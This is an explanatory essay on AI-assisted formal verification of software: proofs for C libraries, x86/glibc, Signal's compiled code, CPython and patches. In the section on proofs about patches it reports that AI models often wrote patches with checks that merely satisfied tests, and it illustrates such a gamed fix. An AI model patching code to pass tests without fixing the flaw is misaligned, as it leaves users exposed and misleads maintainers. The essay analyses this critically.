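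AI agents write these harnesses by reading the library's code and documentation, and they express the rules about call order in temporal logic. The researchers then review each harness by hand. The agents extracted 234 call-order rules for 29 libraries. The table below shows, for a few of these libraries, what share of the public functions appears in each kind of test program.

| Library | What it does | Lines of code | Fuzz target | Verification harness |
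|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgif | Writes GIF images | 1,760 | 100% | 100% |
| cJSON | Reads and writes JSON | 4,002 | 6.5% | 100% |
| zlib | Compresses data | 17,445 | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| libpcap | Captures network traffic | 46,453 | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| zstd | Compresses data | 50,891 | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| leptonica | Processes images | 144,883 | 10.2% | 97.5% |

Across all 29 libraries, the fuzz targets call 22.1% of the functions on average, and the harnesses call 89.3%. Three small libraries, in which the fuzz targets call 85% or more of the functions, raise the fuzz targets' average considerably. The median for the fuzz targets is 9.4%.

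These percentages probably understate how much of each library the fuzz targets cover. They count only the functions that a target calls directly, but a single call to parse a file can run a large part of a library's internal code. Developers also tend to write fuzz targets for the functions that handle untrusted data, where an attacker would start. A proof that covers 6.5% of cJSON's functions could therefore cover much more than 6.5% of the risk. But a target that calls every function may still call each one only once, in a fixed order, so even cgif's 100% doesn't guarantee that other programs can use the library without crashing.

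Nobody has proved any of the harnesses yet. Lim and colleagues published them as challenges for others, and they expect the proofs to be considerably harder. A prover can follow one fixed sequence of calls from start to finish, but to cover any number of calls in any order, it has to find an invariant that holds between calls.

For the invented library, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the size of the block. Write *p* for the position, *c* for the size and *r* for the number of bytes copied. A correct library ensures that *r* ≤ *c* − *p*, so after the call the new position *p* + *r* is at most *c*, and the invariant still holds. The faulty library ensures only that *r* ≤ *c*, so the new position can be almost 2*c* and the proof fails at that step. Real libraries keep much more complicated data between calls, and in several of the smaller projects the AI provers failed on invariants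 that span a whole program.

Running the harnesses as ordinary fuzz targets has already exposed new bugs, which suggests that the gap matters in practice. But the harness approach is less automatic than reusing existing fuzz targets. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used cryptographic libraries, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and a harness covering that many would be too large to review properly.

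### Targets without a proof and proofs without a reader

Claude did not prove every target it tried. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unproved ones so that others can attempt them. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the target contains bugs. Because some attempts failed, the 239 successes are not a random sample, and they presumably lean towards programs that are easier to verify.

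Anthropic is also publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, along with the previously unreleased parts of the trusted base, and has invited others to check them. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries. If these were all the libraries with a target that Claude could prove unchanged, then every proof for the other 91 would be about a patched version. EconoTimes describes the release as a selection, so the number of libraries with proofs only for patched versions may be lower than 91. Anthropic has an obvious reason to hold back proofs about patched versions, since a patch that a maintainer has not yet released would show attackers where the bug is.

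Outsiders can check the public proofs mechanically, but for now they have to trust Anthropic about the others. A proof about a patched library also doesn't reliably apply to the version users have installed. They benefit only after the maintainers accept and release the patch, which can take a long time, as Anthropic's figures for its other bug reports show.

The proofs also can't rule out bugs in which two threads change the same memory at the same time, because the model includes only one thread. They don't cover faulty or oddly behaving hardware either.

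The most practical limit is that few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Anthropic acknowledges that most run them on x86 or ARM processors, in programs that link dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. A dynamically linked program loads a shared copy of the library when it starts, so the exact code depends on the machine. Anthropic and Theorem instead used static linking, which builds a copy of the library into the program, and a much simpler C library called musl. The RISC-V proof does not apply to x86 because compiling the same source for x86 produces different instructions.

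### A proof for x86 and glibc

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a first answer to the hardware problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the result as probably the first published machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 program that contains glibc. The team began in mid-September and used AI models, guided by human experts, to build a model of x86 and Linux in Lean.

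| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit x86, one specific CPU |
| C library | musl | glibc |
| Linking | Static | Static |
| Threads | One | One |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Result | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Full runs of one program, and some other statements |

Much of the difficulty comes from code that runs before `main`, the point where the program's own code begins. Before that point, a plain C program on x86 with glibc typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as one on RISC-V with musl. Many of these instructions prepare glibc's fast routines. For common tasks, glibc contains several versions of the same routine, each tuned to a different kind of processor, and selects one when the program starts.

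Leip gives the example of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps. The glibc version for the team's processor has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps, because it uses special instructions that handle many characters at once. glibc runs this version during start-up, so the team had to reason about it even for a program that never compares text itself.

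The main theorem covers every run from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. It states that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. Unlike Anthropic's theorem, it allows a run to crash or get stuck during start-up, but it still restricts what the program can do before that point, including what it can output. I expect this exception to matter little for security, because a crash that early happens before the program has processed an attacker's input.

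The assumptions are more restrictive. The processor must match the one in the team's test machine, because glibc might select routines on another processor that the proof doesn't cover. Linux must grant the program's requests for memory, nothing outside the program may interfere with it, and the user must not have changed certain glibc settings. A small piece of code that Linux adds to every program must be either absent or identical to the one on the test machine. A server operator could check most of these assumptions, but they would not automatically hold on another computer.

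Zellic and V12 have shown that proofs about x86 and glibc are feasible, which removes one doubt about Anthropic's approach. They have not yet shown that AI can produce such proofs for hundreds of libraries, though they describe that scale as the goal. Their program is still statically linked, so neither project covers dynamic linking, which is how most Linux programs use glibc.

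## Proving the security of Signal's compiled code

A messaging app could satisfy a no-crash theorem like the ones Claude proved and still send every message unencrypted. To rule this out, a theorem has to limit what an attacker can learn, and few fuzz targets check for that. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published theorems of this kind about libsignal, the Rust library that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes the theorems and the AI agents that proved them for compiled code.

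### What Signal promises

The Signal protocol lets two people exchange secret messages through a server that neither trusts, even if one person's phone is off when the other writes. In *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan divides the protocol into a handshake and a ratchet. In the handshake, Alice's phone downloads public keys that Bob's phone left on the server, checks Bob's signature on them, and combines them with its own keys to compute a secret that only their two phones can compute. The ratchet then produces a new key for every message.

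A simplified ratchet starts from a shared key K₀ and repeatedly computes

Kₙ₊₁ = H(Kₙ),

where H is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The phones encrypt message *n* with a key derived from Kₙ and then delete both. A thief who copies K₅ from a phone can compute K₆ and everything after it, but cannot get back to K₄. To shut the thief out again, the phones regularly agree on a fresh secret *s* and compute H(Kₙ, *s*) instead. A thief who only listens to the traffic never learns *s*.

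Signal's main guarantees correspond to parts of this design:

- Forward secrecy means that an attacker who steals keys today still cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that a conversation recovers after an attacker has stolen keys once, so later messages are secret again.
- Authentication means that a message Bob's phone accepts as Alice's really came from Alice's phone.

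Basin et al. note in *A Formal Analysis of the iMessage PQ3 Messaging Protocol* that Signal provides post-compromise security only against passive attackers, who listen to traffic without altering it, whereas Apple's design for iMessage also provides it against active ones. In Signal, an attacker who has stolen secrets and can alter the traffic could replace the fresh secrets and stay in the conversation.

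An attacker could also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later with a quantum computer. Signal therefore updated both parts of the protocol with key exchanges designed to resist quantum computers. The new handshake is PQXDH, and the new ratchet is the Triple Ratchet, which extends the Double Ratchet.

### Symbolic and computational proofs

To prove any of these guarantees, researchers first have to say what an attacker can do. They have two standard ways to do this.

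A symbolic proof treats cryptography as perfect. Messages are formulas instead of strings of bits, and the attacker can manipulate them only by fixed rules. For encryption, the rules might be:

- an attacker who has `enc(k, m)` and `k` can obtain `m`;
- an attacker who has `k` and `m` can build `enc(k, m)`.

The attacker also controls the network, so it sees every message and can send anything it can build. A message is secret if no sequence of these steps produces it.

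Software can search for such sequences automatically. Symbolic Software (2026) gives an example in Verifpal, a tool for analysing protocols, that models Signal's older handshake and three ratchet messages. The model ends with Alice and Bob leaking their long-term keys, which tests forward secrecy, meaning whether earlier messages stay secret after such a leak. The example omits one question mark, the symbol that makes Alice stop if Bob's signature is invalid, so she checks the signature but ignores the result. Verifpal took 0.28 seconds to find that the first message was no longer secret, and printed the steps of an attack.

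The symbolic approach is weak in that it assumes an attacker either has a key or doesn't, so it can't distinguish a cipher that leaks a tenth of each message from a perfect one. Proofs of each part of a protocol can also miss a problem in how the parts connect. positive-intentions' *ProVerif Verification*, which documents a small project's models of a Signal-style protocol, acknowledges that its combined model doesn't link the handshake to the ratchet with a channel, which limits what the model can establish about whole conversations.

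A computational proof allows the attacker to be any program with a realistic running time, working on actual bits, and bounds its chance of success. In a typical set-up, the attacker chooses two messages, Alice encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. Blind guessing works half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

Adv = |Pr[correct guess] − ½|.

The proof then replaces parts of the protocol with ideal versions, one at a time:

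1. Replace the handshake secret with a random number. An attacker whose success rate changed noticeably could be used to break the key exchange, so the rate changes by at most ε₁, the chance of breaking the key exchange.
2. Replace the message key derived from that secret with a random key. This changes the rate by at most ε₂, the chance of telling derived keys from random ones.
3. Replace Alice's message with a row of zeros before encrypting it. This changes the rate by at most ε₃, the chance of breaking the cipher.

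After the last step, nothing that the attacker sees depends on the message, so it can only guess. Therefore

Adv ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

If each ε is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (an invented figure), the advantage is below 2⁻⁹⁸. A real proof has to repeat the argument for many messages. For a trillion messages, or about 2⁴⁰, the bound would weaken to about 2⁻⁵⁸, which is still negligible.

Such a bound is useful only if each ε is small, which the proof has to assume. Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, which covers the design of the new handshake, assumes that nobody can forge Signal's signatures, that the hash function behaves like a random function, and that the cipher both hides messages and exposes tampering. It also assumes that signatures and key exchange use separate keys, although Signal uses the same long-term key for both.

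DeepMind's team used both methods. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports the division as follows:

| | Symbolic | Computational |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of cryptography | Perfect | Breakable with a small probability |
| Attacker | Has a quantum computer in the future | Has only ordinary computers |
| Part of the protocol | Handshake | Handshake and Triple Ratchet together |
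| What the proofs established | Handshake secrecy | Confidentiality, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security |

The evidence about quantum attackers is therefore weaker than the evidence about ordinary ones, and it covers less of the protocol. Cryspen's earlier computational proof goes further, showing forward secrecy against quantum attackers provided that nobody could forge the signature at the time of the handshake. Cryspen calls this the first machine-checked post-quantum security proof of a real-world protocol. But it concerns the published design, which an implementation can depart from, and the proof about quantum attacks on Signal's code is more idealised.

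### From the design to machine code

The system that DeepMind used, AlphaProof Code, has four parts, which address several of the problems that arose in smaller AI proof projects.

An agent guided by researchers writes the specifications in Lean. For Signal, the researchers and several AI models translated the protocol's security goals into formal statements, and people reviewed each statement.

The proofs use a formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that nearly all phones use. Like Anthropic's model of RISC-V, it describes what the compiled instructions do, so the proofs don't depend on the Rust compiler being correct.

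A team of autonomous agents then writes the proofs. These agents ran on Google's model Gemini Carbon.

Finally, a gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirms that it establishes the approved specification, so an agent can't succeed by weakening the theorem.

The missing question mark in the Verifpal example shows why the compiled program matters. A compiler might turn the correct version of that step into something like this:

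```
    bl    verify_signature   // puts 1 in w0 if valid, 0 if not
    cbz   w0, reject         // if w0 is 0, go to "reject"
    bl    derive_secret      // otherwise compute the secret
```

In a model of the design, Alice checks the signature because a line in the model makes her do so. A proof about the compiled program has to show that every run that reaches `derive_secret` has passed the check, that the value in `w0` at that point is still the result of the check, and that the key Alice uses afterwards is the one whose signature she checked. Without the `cbz` instruction, the program wouldn't crash and would behave differently only when an attacker sent a false key, so ordinary tests would probably miss the mistake.

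Once the proof has linked the instructions to the protocol's steps, the symbolic or computational argument can proceed much as it would for a protocol design.

### How much proof and how much trust

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean. In the summary of DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri put the figure at "over three million", but Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes the body of the announcement as giving over six million. The lower figure may be out of date.

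The program is small by comparison. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, gives its size as 560 KB. AArch64 instructions take up four bytes each, so if all of that were instructions there would be about 140,000 of them, and the ratio would be

6,500,000 / 140,000 ≈ 46 lines of proof per instruction.

Anthropic's typical no-crash proof has about 33. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and proof assistants, and some of the 560 KB may be data. Still, the ratios are surprisingly close for such different theorems. This may be because much of a machine-code proof consists of working out what the instructions do to registers and memory, which takes about the same effort whatever the theorem is.

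Lean's checker goes through the six million lines of proof, so nobody has to read them all. People do need to read the roughly 26,000 lines that contain the security specifications and the AArch64 model. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of Lean, but still about five times the length of seL4's specification. Reviewing these lines takes knowledge of both cryptography and ARM processors.

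The agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1% of it for closer human review. If that means 1% of the Lean code, people have around 65,000 lines to review. The announcement presents this as a great saving of time, which it is if the agents marked the right places, but an agent that misunderstood a specification could also fail to flag it.

The work took four weeks, or about 0.7 person-years even if all nine of the paper's authors worked on it full time. The first seL4 proof took 20.5 person-years, but it was a different kind of theorem and the figure includes building tools. The DeepMind figure is probably too low, because it likely excludes the time spent developing AlphaProof Code. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, an article on VPNLab.io, reports that the work built partly on earlier verification of Signal done without AI. By the time DeepMind began,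 researchers had spent years working out how to state Signal's guarantees precisely, which is the hardest part of a security proof to hand to a model.

According to the same article, Google describes the agents' approach as computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before it could scale to all software.

### Two old bugs put back

A security specification can be accidentally empty. If DeepMind's specification had assumed that the attacker never sends anything, the theorem might have been easy to prove, but it would also have been true of a program that skipped every signature check.

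To guard against this, the team put two real bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into test copies of the program. For both copies, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a symbolic security theorem. These proofs are much better evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, which might only have meant that the agents weren't good enough.

The test shows that the symbolic specification is strict enough to exclude at least these two mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the computational theorems, which have different specifications. The team also chose the bugs itself, knowing they were bugs, so the test is weak evidence of whether the system would find unknown ones.

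DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the code it covered, whereas Anthropic's no-crash project found hundreds of bugs in the libraries it covered. DeepMind's result is unsurprising, because researchers have examined Signal's protocol so often. Earlier in 2026, researchers modelled the design of the Double Ratchet with all its features, including messages that arrive out of order, and found three attacks that weakened or broke forward secrecy. They confirmed two of these in Signal's main implementation and found the third in the specification. Signal's developers fixed all three.

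### What the proofs leave out

The verified program is a small command-line tool that the team linked to libsignal version 0.105.4 and to spqr, the library for the post-quantum part of the ratchet. The standard Rust compiler built it for Linux on 64-bit ARM. The tool sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages, and the ten theorems concern those operations. They don't cover the following:

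- **Group chats.** The team left these for future work.
- **The phone apps.** Chaudhuri and colleagues expect the results to carry over to the Android and iOS apps only if those apps run the protocol code unchanged. The apps also contain a great deal of other code, such as the part that tells a user that a contact's key has changed.
- **Side channels.** These are leaks through timing, power use and similar physical effects.
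- **Key generation.** The theorems say nothing about a phone that produces predictable keys, and an attacker who could predict the keys could read the messages.
- **Several devices on one account.** Many people use Signal on a laptop as well as a phone.

Side channels are a practical concern for this kind of cryptography. Bhargavan describes KyberSlash, a flaw in several implementations of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. The code divided a number that depended on secret data, and on some processors the time a division takes depends on the number being divided. The output was always correct, so a theorem about outputs would have held. Bhargavan's team noticed the flaw while verifying its own Rust code, which suggests that verification can uncover such problems even when the final theorem doesn't cover them.

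The proofs also assume that the cryptographic building blocks are secure, and they offer no protection if somebody has taken over the phone, because that person can read messages on the screen.

Some press coverage claimed more than the proofs show. The WIRED article that Schneier quotes describes the work as independent validation of the cryptography that protects the Signal app, Google Messages and WhatsApp. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, but DeepMind examined Signal's own library, not WhatsApp's software. Assurance about WhatsApp requires other work, such as *From Specs to Apps* (2026), which verifies and monitors models of both apps. DeepMind is also part of Google, which uses the protocol in Google Messages, so the validation is independent of Signal but not of everyone with a stake in the result.

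### Whether this was a first

According to the VPNLab.io article, DeepMind described this as the first formal verification, by any method, of an implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol. The paper makes a narrower claim, that these are the first proofs to connect protocol-level guarantees to the "unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation".

The broader claim is wrong if taken literally, because miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, came years earlier. Researchers had also verified implementations of Signal itself. In 2017 Kobeissi, Bhargavan and Blanchet wrote one in a restricted form of JavaScript, from which a tool could extract a symbolic model, and in 2019 another group produced a verified version in F\*.

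The narrower claim is better supported, because in each of those projects the researchers wrote new code with verification in mind, whereas DeepMind's agents worked on a library that Signal's developers had written for other reasons and that people already use. However, the team wrote the small program around the library, so "unmodified" describes only the library.

The difference matters for premise 5, that people will adopt verified code. Using miTLS meant giving up existing software, which may be partly why it has few users. If AI can verify existing code as it stands, nobody has to switch. Anthropic's proofs also let people keep their existing software, but many required patching the code first, and all were about RISC-V.

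### Signal Shot

Signal Shot, a public project, has the same goal but takes a different route. Lean's June 2026 presentation describes it as a "moonshot" to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. Its partners are Signal, the organisation that develops Lean, and the Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark.

de Moura's slides explain the method, which is to translate the Rust code into Lean with Aeneas and then prove the translation correct, with AI helping to write the proofs. Microsoft used the same combination for SymCrypt. A protocol is harder than a single algorithm because it keeps data between messages, so the proofs need invariants that hold throughout a conversation. Teams that use Aeneas have also run into Rust code that it cannot translate.

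| | AlphaProof Code | Signal Shot |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the proofs concern | One compiled program | Rust source, translated into Lean |
| Extra parts to trust | Model of AArch64 | Aeneas and the Rust compiler |
| Who runs it | Google DeepMind and Google | Signal and two non-profit organisations |
| Status | Proofs published in November 2026 | Under way in June 2026 |

Signal Shot's progress is easiest to see at its lowest level. Slides by Tegmark include a public map that shows the verification status of each function in curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the arithmetic behind Signal's key exchange. Volunteers and staff coordinate the remaining work through a public task list. This is slower than having one company's agents do everything in a month, but outsiders can follow the work and contribute to it.

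A proof about the source code would still be useful even though DeepMind finished first. DeepMind's proof covers only one compiled program, but a proof about the Rust source would apply to iPhones, Android phones and laptops, as long as the compiler is correct. Verified arithmetic would also support DeepMind's assumption that the building blocks are sound.

The two projects can share much of their work because both use Lean and DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs for others to build on. They also have people in common. Kohli, Chaudhuri and de Moura all sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a shared Lean library for computer science that is one of Signal Shot's components.

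## How bug finding and proving help each other

Claude's attempts to prove that open-source libraries never crash also exposed hundreds of bugs. Bug finding can in turn keep provers from wasting days on a false theorem. If it saves enough work, better AI bug finding reduces the work needed for proofs as well as raising demand for them.

### What a stuck proof means

In the version of `read_at` with the typo `i <= n`, the proof gets stuck because `i ≤ n` does not imply `i < n`. The proof may be missing a fact, such as a promise that no caller ever passes `i = n`, or the program may be wrong. Here it is easy to see that `i = n` satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a proof with thousands of steps, the goal may depend on an invariant that the prover guessed, and it is hard to tell a bad guess from a bug in the program.

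Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, describes the "galling experience" of learning after many hours that a goal is false. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain and verifies parts of it in Rocq, reports that AI agents will also spend days trying to prove a false property, often going in circles, but find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. Its engineers now write the specification, ask them for counterexamples, fix the design, ask again, and only then ask for a proof.

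A rough calculation with invented figures suggests why it makes sense to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Suppose an agent wastes 48 hours trying to prove each false statement, and a one-hour search finds a counterexample half the time when one exists. The search then saves an average of 24 hours per false statement, so it saves time overall if more than one statement in 24 is false.

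A counterexample is also much better evidence of a bug than a failed proof, because anyone can run it on the real program. An agent can also prove that the requirement is false, as DeepMind's agents did for the two old Signal bugs. If it can do neither, it has learned very little about whether the requirement holds. For example, Claude was stuck for four days on the Rust theorem that cost Fiducia $3,000, even though the theorem was true.

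### Bugs that a model missed without a specification

Monad processes transactions in two stages. It first agrees on their order, using account balances that are three blocks out of date, and then executes them. If a sender had spent the money for the fee by then, the whole chain would halt. Monad therefore reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. The main theorem is that the sender of every transaction accepted in the first stage can pay its fee in the second.

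In July 2025, the team spent four person-weeks proving this by hand for a model of the design. In the original design, the check at the end of a transaction covered only the sender's balance. But if Alice has delegated control of her account to a program on the blockchain, Bob's transaction can trigger code that empties it, and then Alice's next transaction can't pay. The team found this mistake during the proof, before anyone had written the code. When they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same design document in June 2026, it missed this mistake but found a different, perhaps subtler one.

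A later bug, which appeared only when transactions ran in parallel in certain orders, crashed a test machine. Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find it when given the code and the design document. When given a formal specification of the function, it first wrote an invalid proof sketch and found the bug only when asked for a counterexample.

Category Labs warns that its sample is too small for definite conclusions. It also changed both the request and the specification, so it is hard to know which change helped. The advantage of attempting a proof may not last for any particular bug. Opus 4.6 missed another of the design mistakes in a plain review and found it while attempting a proof, but Opus 4.8 found it in a plain review.

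### 418 bug reports from a formal copy of Python

Python's manual covers normal use, but in unusual cases the language is effectively whatever CPython, its standard implementation, does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, describe how Claude Opus 5.5 agents have been copying its functions into Lean in four steps:

1. An agent rewrites the function in Lean line by line, including its error messages.
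2. It runs the copy against real Python on 50,000 or more awkward inputs, and treats any difference as a mistake in the copy.
3. It chooses a rule that the function ought to obey and proves it, or else proves that the function breaks the rule.
4. A second agent, which did none of the work, compares the result with the original and tries to break it.

One of the functions counts the numbers in a Python range. For `range(0, 10, 3)`, which gives 0, 3, 6 and 9, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0) / 3 = 4. The C code uses arithmetic that wraps around at 2^64, and the Lean copy reproduces this. CPython also has a slower version for very large numbers and code that chooses between the two. The agents proved that all three together always give the correct count.

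By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed the fourth step, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython. Its 613,318 lines of Lean included 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most describe small bugs, but about 55 describe bugs that let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

The headline figures count reports and don't include how many of them Python's maintainers have accepted. When an agent proves that a rule fails, Lean rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but a maintainer still has to agree that Python was supposed to obey the rule. In the forum thread *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)*, a contributor who hand-checked some other AI-written reports about CPython describes false positives and duplicates.

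That thread is also a reason to doubt that proving is the best way to find bugs. It is about a review tool that writes no proofs, and the number of confirmed bugs in the thread's title is higher than the number Andrews and Zhang have reported. The comparison is rough because the two projects looked at different code.

Andrews and Zhang first asked for at least one proof about every function, but a review found that fewer than half of the functions it checked had useful proofs. One theorem was that if the counting function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. The second agent now asks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same theorem. For one file, it accepted none of 142 functions in its first review and 135 in its fifth. Weak theorems also expose fewer bugs, because a bug can block a proof only if the theorem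 rules it out.

### Why a doubtful model can still find real bugs

Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, had Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for modelling systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 bug fixes, some for bugs that depended on the order in which parts of the program ran. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real, but object that the formal model was only Claude's interpretation of the code, so the exercise doesn't establish that the code is correct.

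If Claude misreads the code and reports a bug that isn't there, a programmer who tries to reproduce the bug will notice. But if Claude proves the misread version correct, nothing fails and nobody has a reason to look. So a model of the code that nobody has reviewed may be good enough for finding bugs, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee.

One way to improve such a model is to alternate between testing and proving. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) applies this to two widely used libraries for Raft, a protocol that lets several computers keep identical copies of the same data. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models from the code. The team, whose company sells software testing, then switched between checking the model on small cases, testing the real libraries and attempting proofs. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model. They stopped when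 the proofs succeeded and the model allowed every test run. The proofs cover the designs with the fixes applied, and the evidence that the code matches those designs still comes from tests.

### Turning a bug into a rule

Bug finding can also supply properties to prove. In *The wrong crash*, Bergmann (2026) expressed what two serious bugs in the programming language PHP had in common as a rule that a program can check. The rule is that data that survives the end of a web request must not contain pointers to memory that belonged to the request. Two weeks after PHP's developers released the fixes, a run meant to confirm a known bug crashed in an unexpected place, and the check identified the variable at fault. The crash came from a third vulnerability, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

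Bergmann's check covers only the runs that somebody tries, but a proof of the same rule would cover every request. The hard part is deciding what to prove, and the two earlier bugs had already suggested this rule.

AI agents can guess properties of code before anyone has found a bug. In 2025, Anthropic presented an agent that reads function names, comments and type annotations, infers properties the code should have, and tests them on generated inputs. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a similar loop, in which a model has to write down its assumptions about the code so that a fuzzer can try to violate them. A property that survives testing is a candidate theorem, though it may be a harmless coincidence.

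### Bugs that don't crash

Crashes are convenient for bug hunters and provers because everyone agrees they are failures. A logic bug breaks a rule about what the program is supposed to do, often one that nobody wrote down. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` means any character followed by "abb", or else a single "b". It should match all of "zabb", but an older version of the library returned only "b". Nothing crashed, so a fuzzer would detect the bug only if it had the right answer to compare with, which testers call an oracle. matklad recommends writing a second, slower version that is easier to get right and checking that the two give the same answers.

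Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested what AI can do without such an oracle. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers collected 21 known logic bugs, nine of them in the database program SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched code. It counted as finding a bug if it submitted an input on which the patched and unpatched versions gave different results. For each bug, the researchers ran three trials with only the code (the "blind" trials), then three in which they also gave Claude the violated rule.

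| Method | Found blind | Found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of specific values and uses a logic solver to find which inputs lead to each execution path. An informal correctness proof is an argument that the code is correct, written without a proof assistant.

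Anthropic concludes that the simplest methods worked best. This is only weak evidence against formalisation, because none of the four methods produced a machine-checked proof, and the gap between 11 and 8 could be due to chance. Having the rule mattered much more than the choice between the top two methods. It nearly doubled code review's score and more than doubled that of informal proofs. Writing down the rule is the first step of formal verification, so the experiment arguably supports that part of the work.

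But the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke, which is a large hint. Someone looking for unknown bugs would have to write down many rules without knowing which one the code might break, and would have no patched version to compare with. Newer models seem to need the hint less, though. In blind code review, Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs and Claude Opus 4.5 found five. In a separate round, the researchers found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and two other systems.

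Search still gives no clear sign of when it has finished. Category Labs discusses an estimate that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If one search finds *n*₁ bugs, a second finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, the total is roughly

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two of Google's tools on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. If that means 25% of all the bugs that either tool found, then about 16 were the same, the estimated total *N* is about 100, and the tools missed about 35. But Groß thinks the 25% figure is too low, and separate experiments put the overlap at about 60%. In that case *N* is about 54 and the tools missed only about three. The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent, which they may not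 be. A proof that no bugs of a given kind remain would replace these estimates, but only for a kind that somebody can define.

### Proofs about patches

AI models also write patches, which are often wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. They counted a patch as successful if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates, often fixing only some of the vulnerable code or adding checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

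Suppose a test exposes the typo in `read_at` by reading position 3 of a three-number array. A model could "fix" it like this:

```c
if (i <= n && i != 3)
```

The test now passes, but the code still reads out of bounds at position 4 of a four-number array, and it now returns the fallback for position 3 of a longer array, which is a valid position.

Two theorems would catch this. Let *P* be the old program, *P′* the patched one, and *B* the set of inputs on which *P* breaks the rule:

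- for every input *x*, *P′*(*x*) obeys the rule;
- for every input *x* outside *B*, *P′*(*x*) = *P*(*x*).

The patch above fails both theorems. An overcautious patch, `if (n > 0 && i < n - 1)`, satisfies the first because it never reads outside the array, but fails the second at the last valid position. The correct patch satisfies both, with *B* containing only the calls where `i` equals `n`.

The second theorem is attractive because the old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write down everything the program should do. Anthropic used such proofs to discourage Claude from removing functionality in its patches. They could also help with the backlog of reported flaws. A maintainer reviewing a patch worries about what else it might break. With such a proof, the maintainer would only need to look at the inputs in *B*, but would still have to decide what the program should do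 with them.

But many good patches would fail the second theorem. A maintainer may reject a whole family of malformed files, including some that the old program handled harmlessly. The maintainer would then have to define a larger set of permitted changes. Logic bugs are harder still, because defining *B* requires the missing rule. For the pattern-matching bug, *B* would contain every pair of pattern and text for which the old library returned the wrong match, and identifying those pairs requires a specification of pattern matching.

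## Whether the specification and the model match reality

Premise 4 is that the work on specifications and formal models does not cancel the gain from easier proofs. AI could do much of that work too, but a proof checker can't catch its mistakes there, so people could end up with valid proofs based on a wrong specification or an inaccurate model.

A verified program can still misbehave if the formal model differs from the program, the specification differs from what people intended, or the trusted base contains a bug, for instance in the software that runs the program.

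### When the model differs from the program

Researchers once asked Claude to write a formal model of the Raft implementation in etcd, a widely used distributed database. The TLA+ model it wrote passed the syntax checks and ran without errors, but it closely resembled the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper and reflected little of how etcd works.

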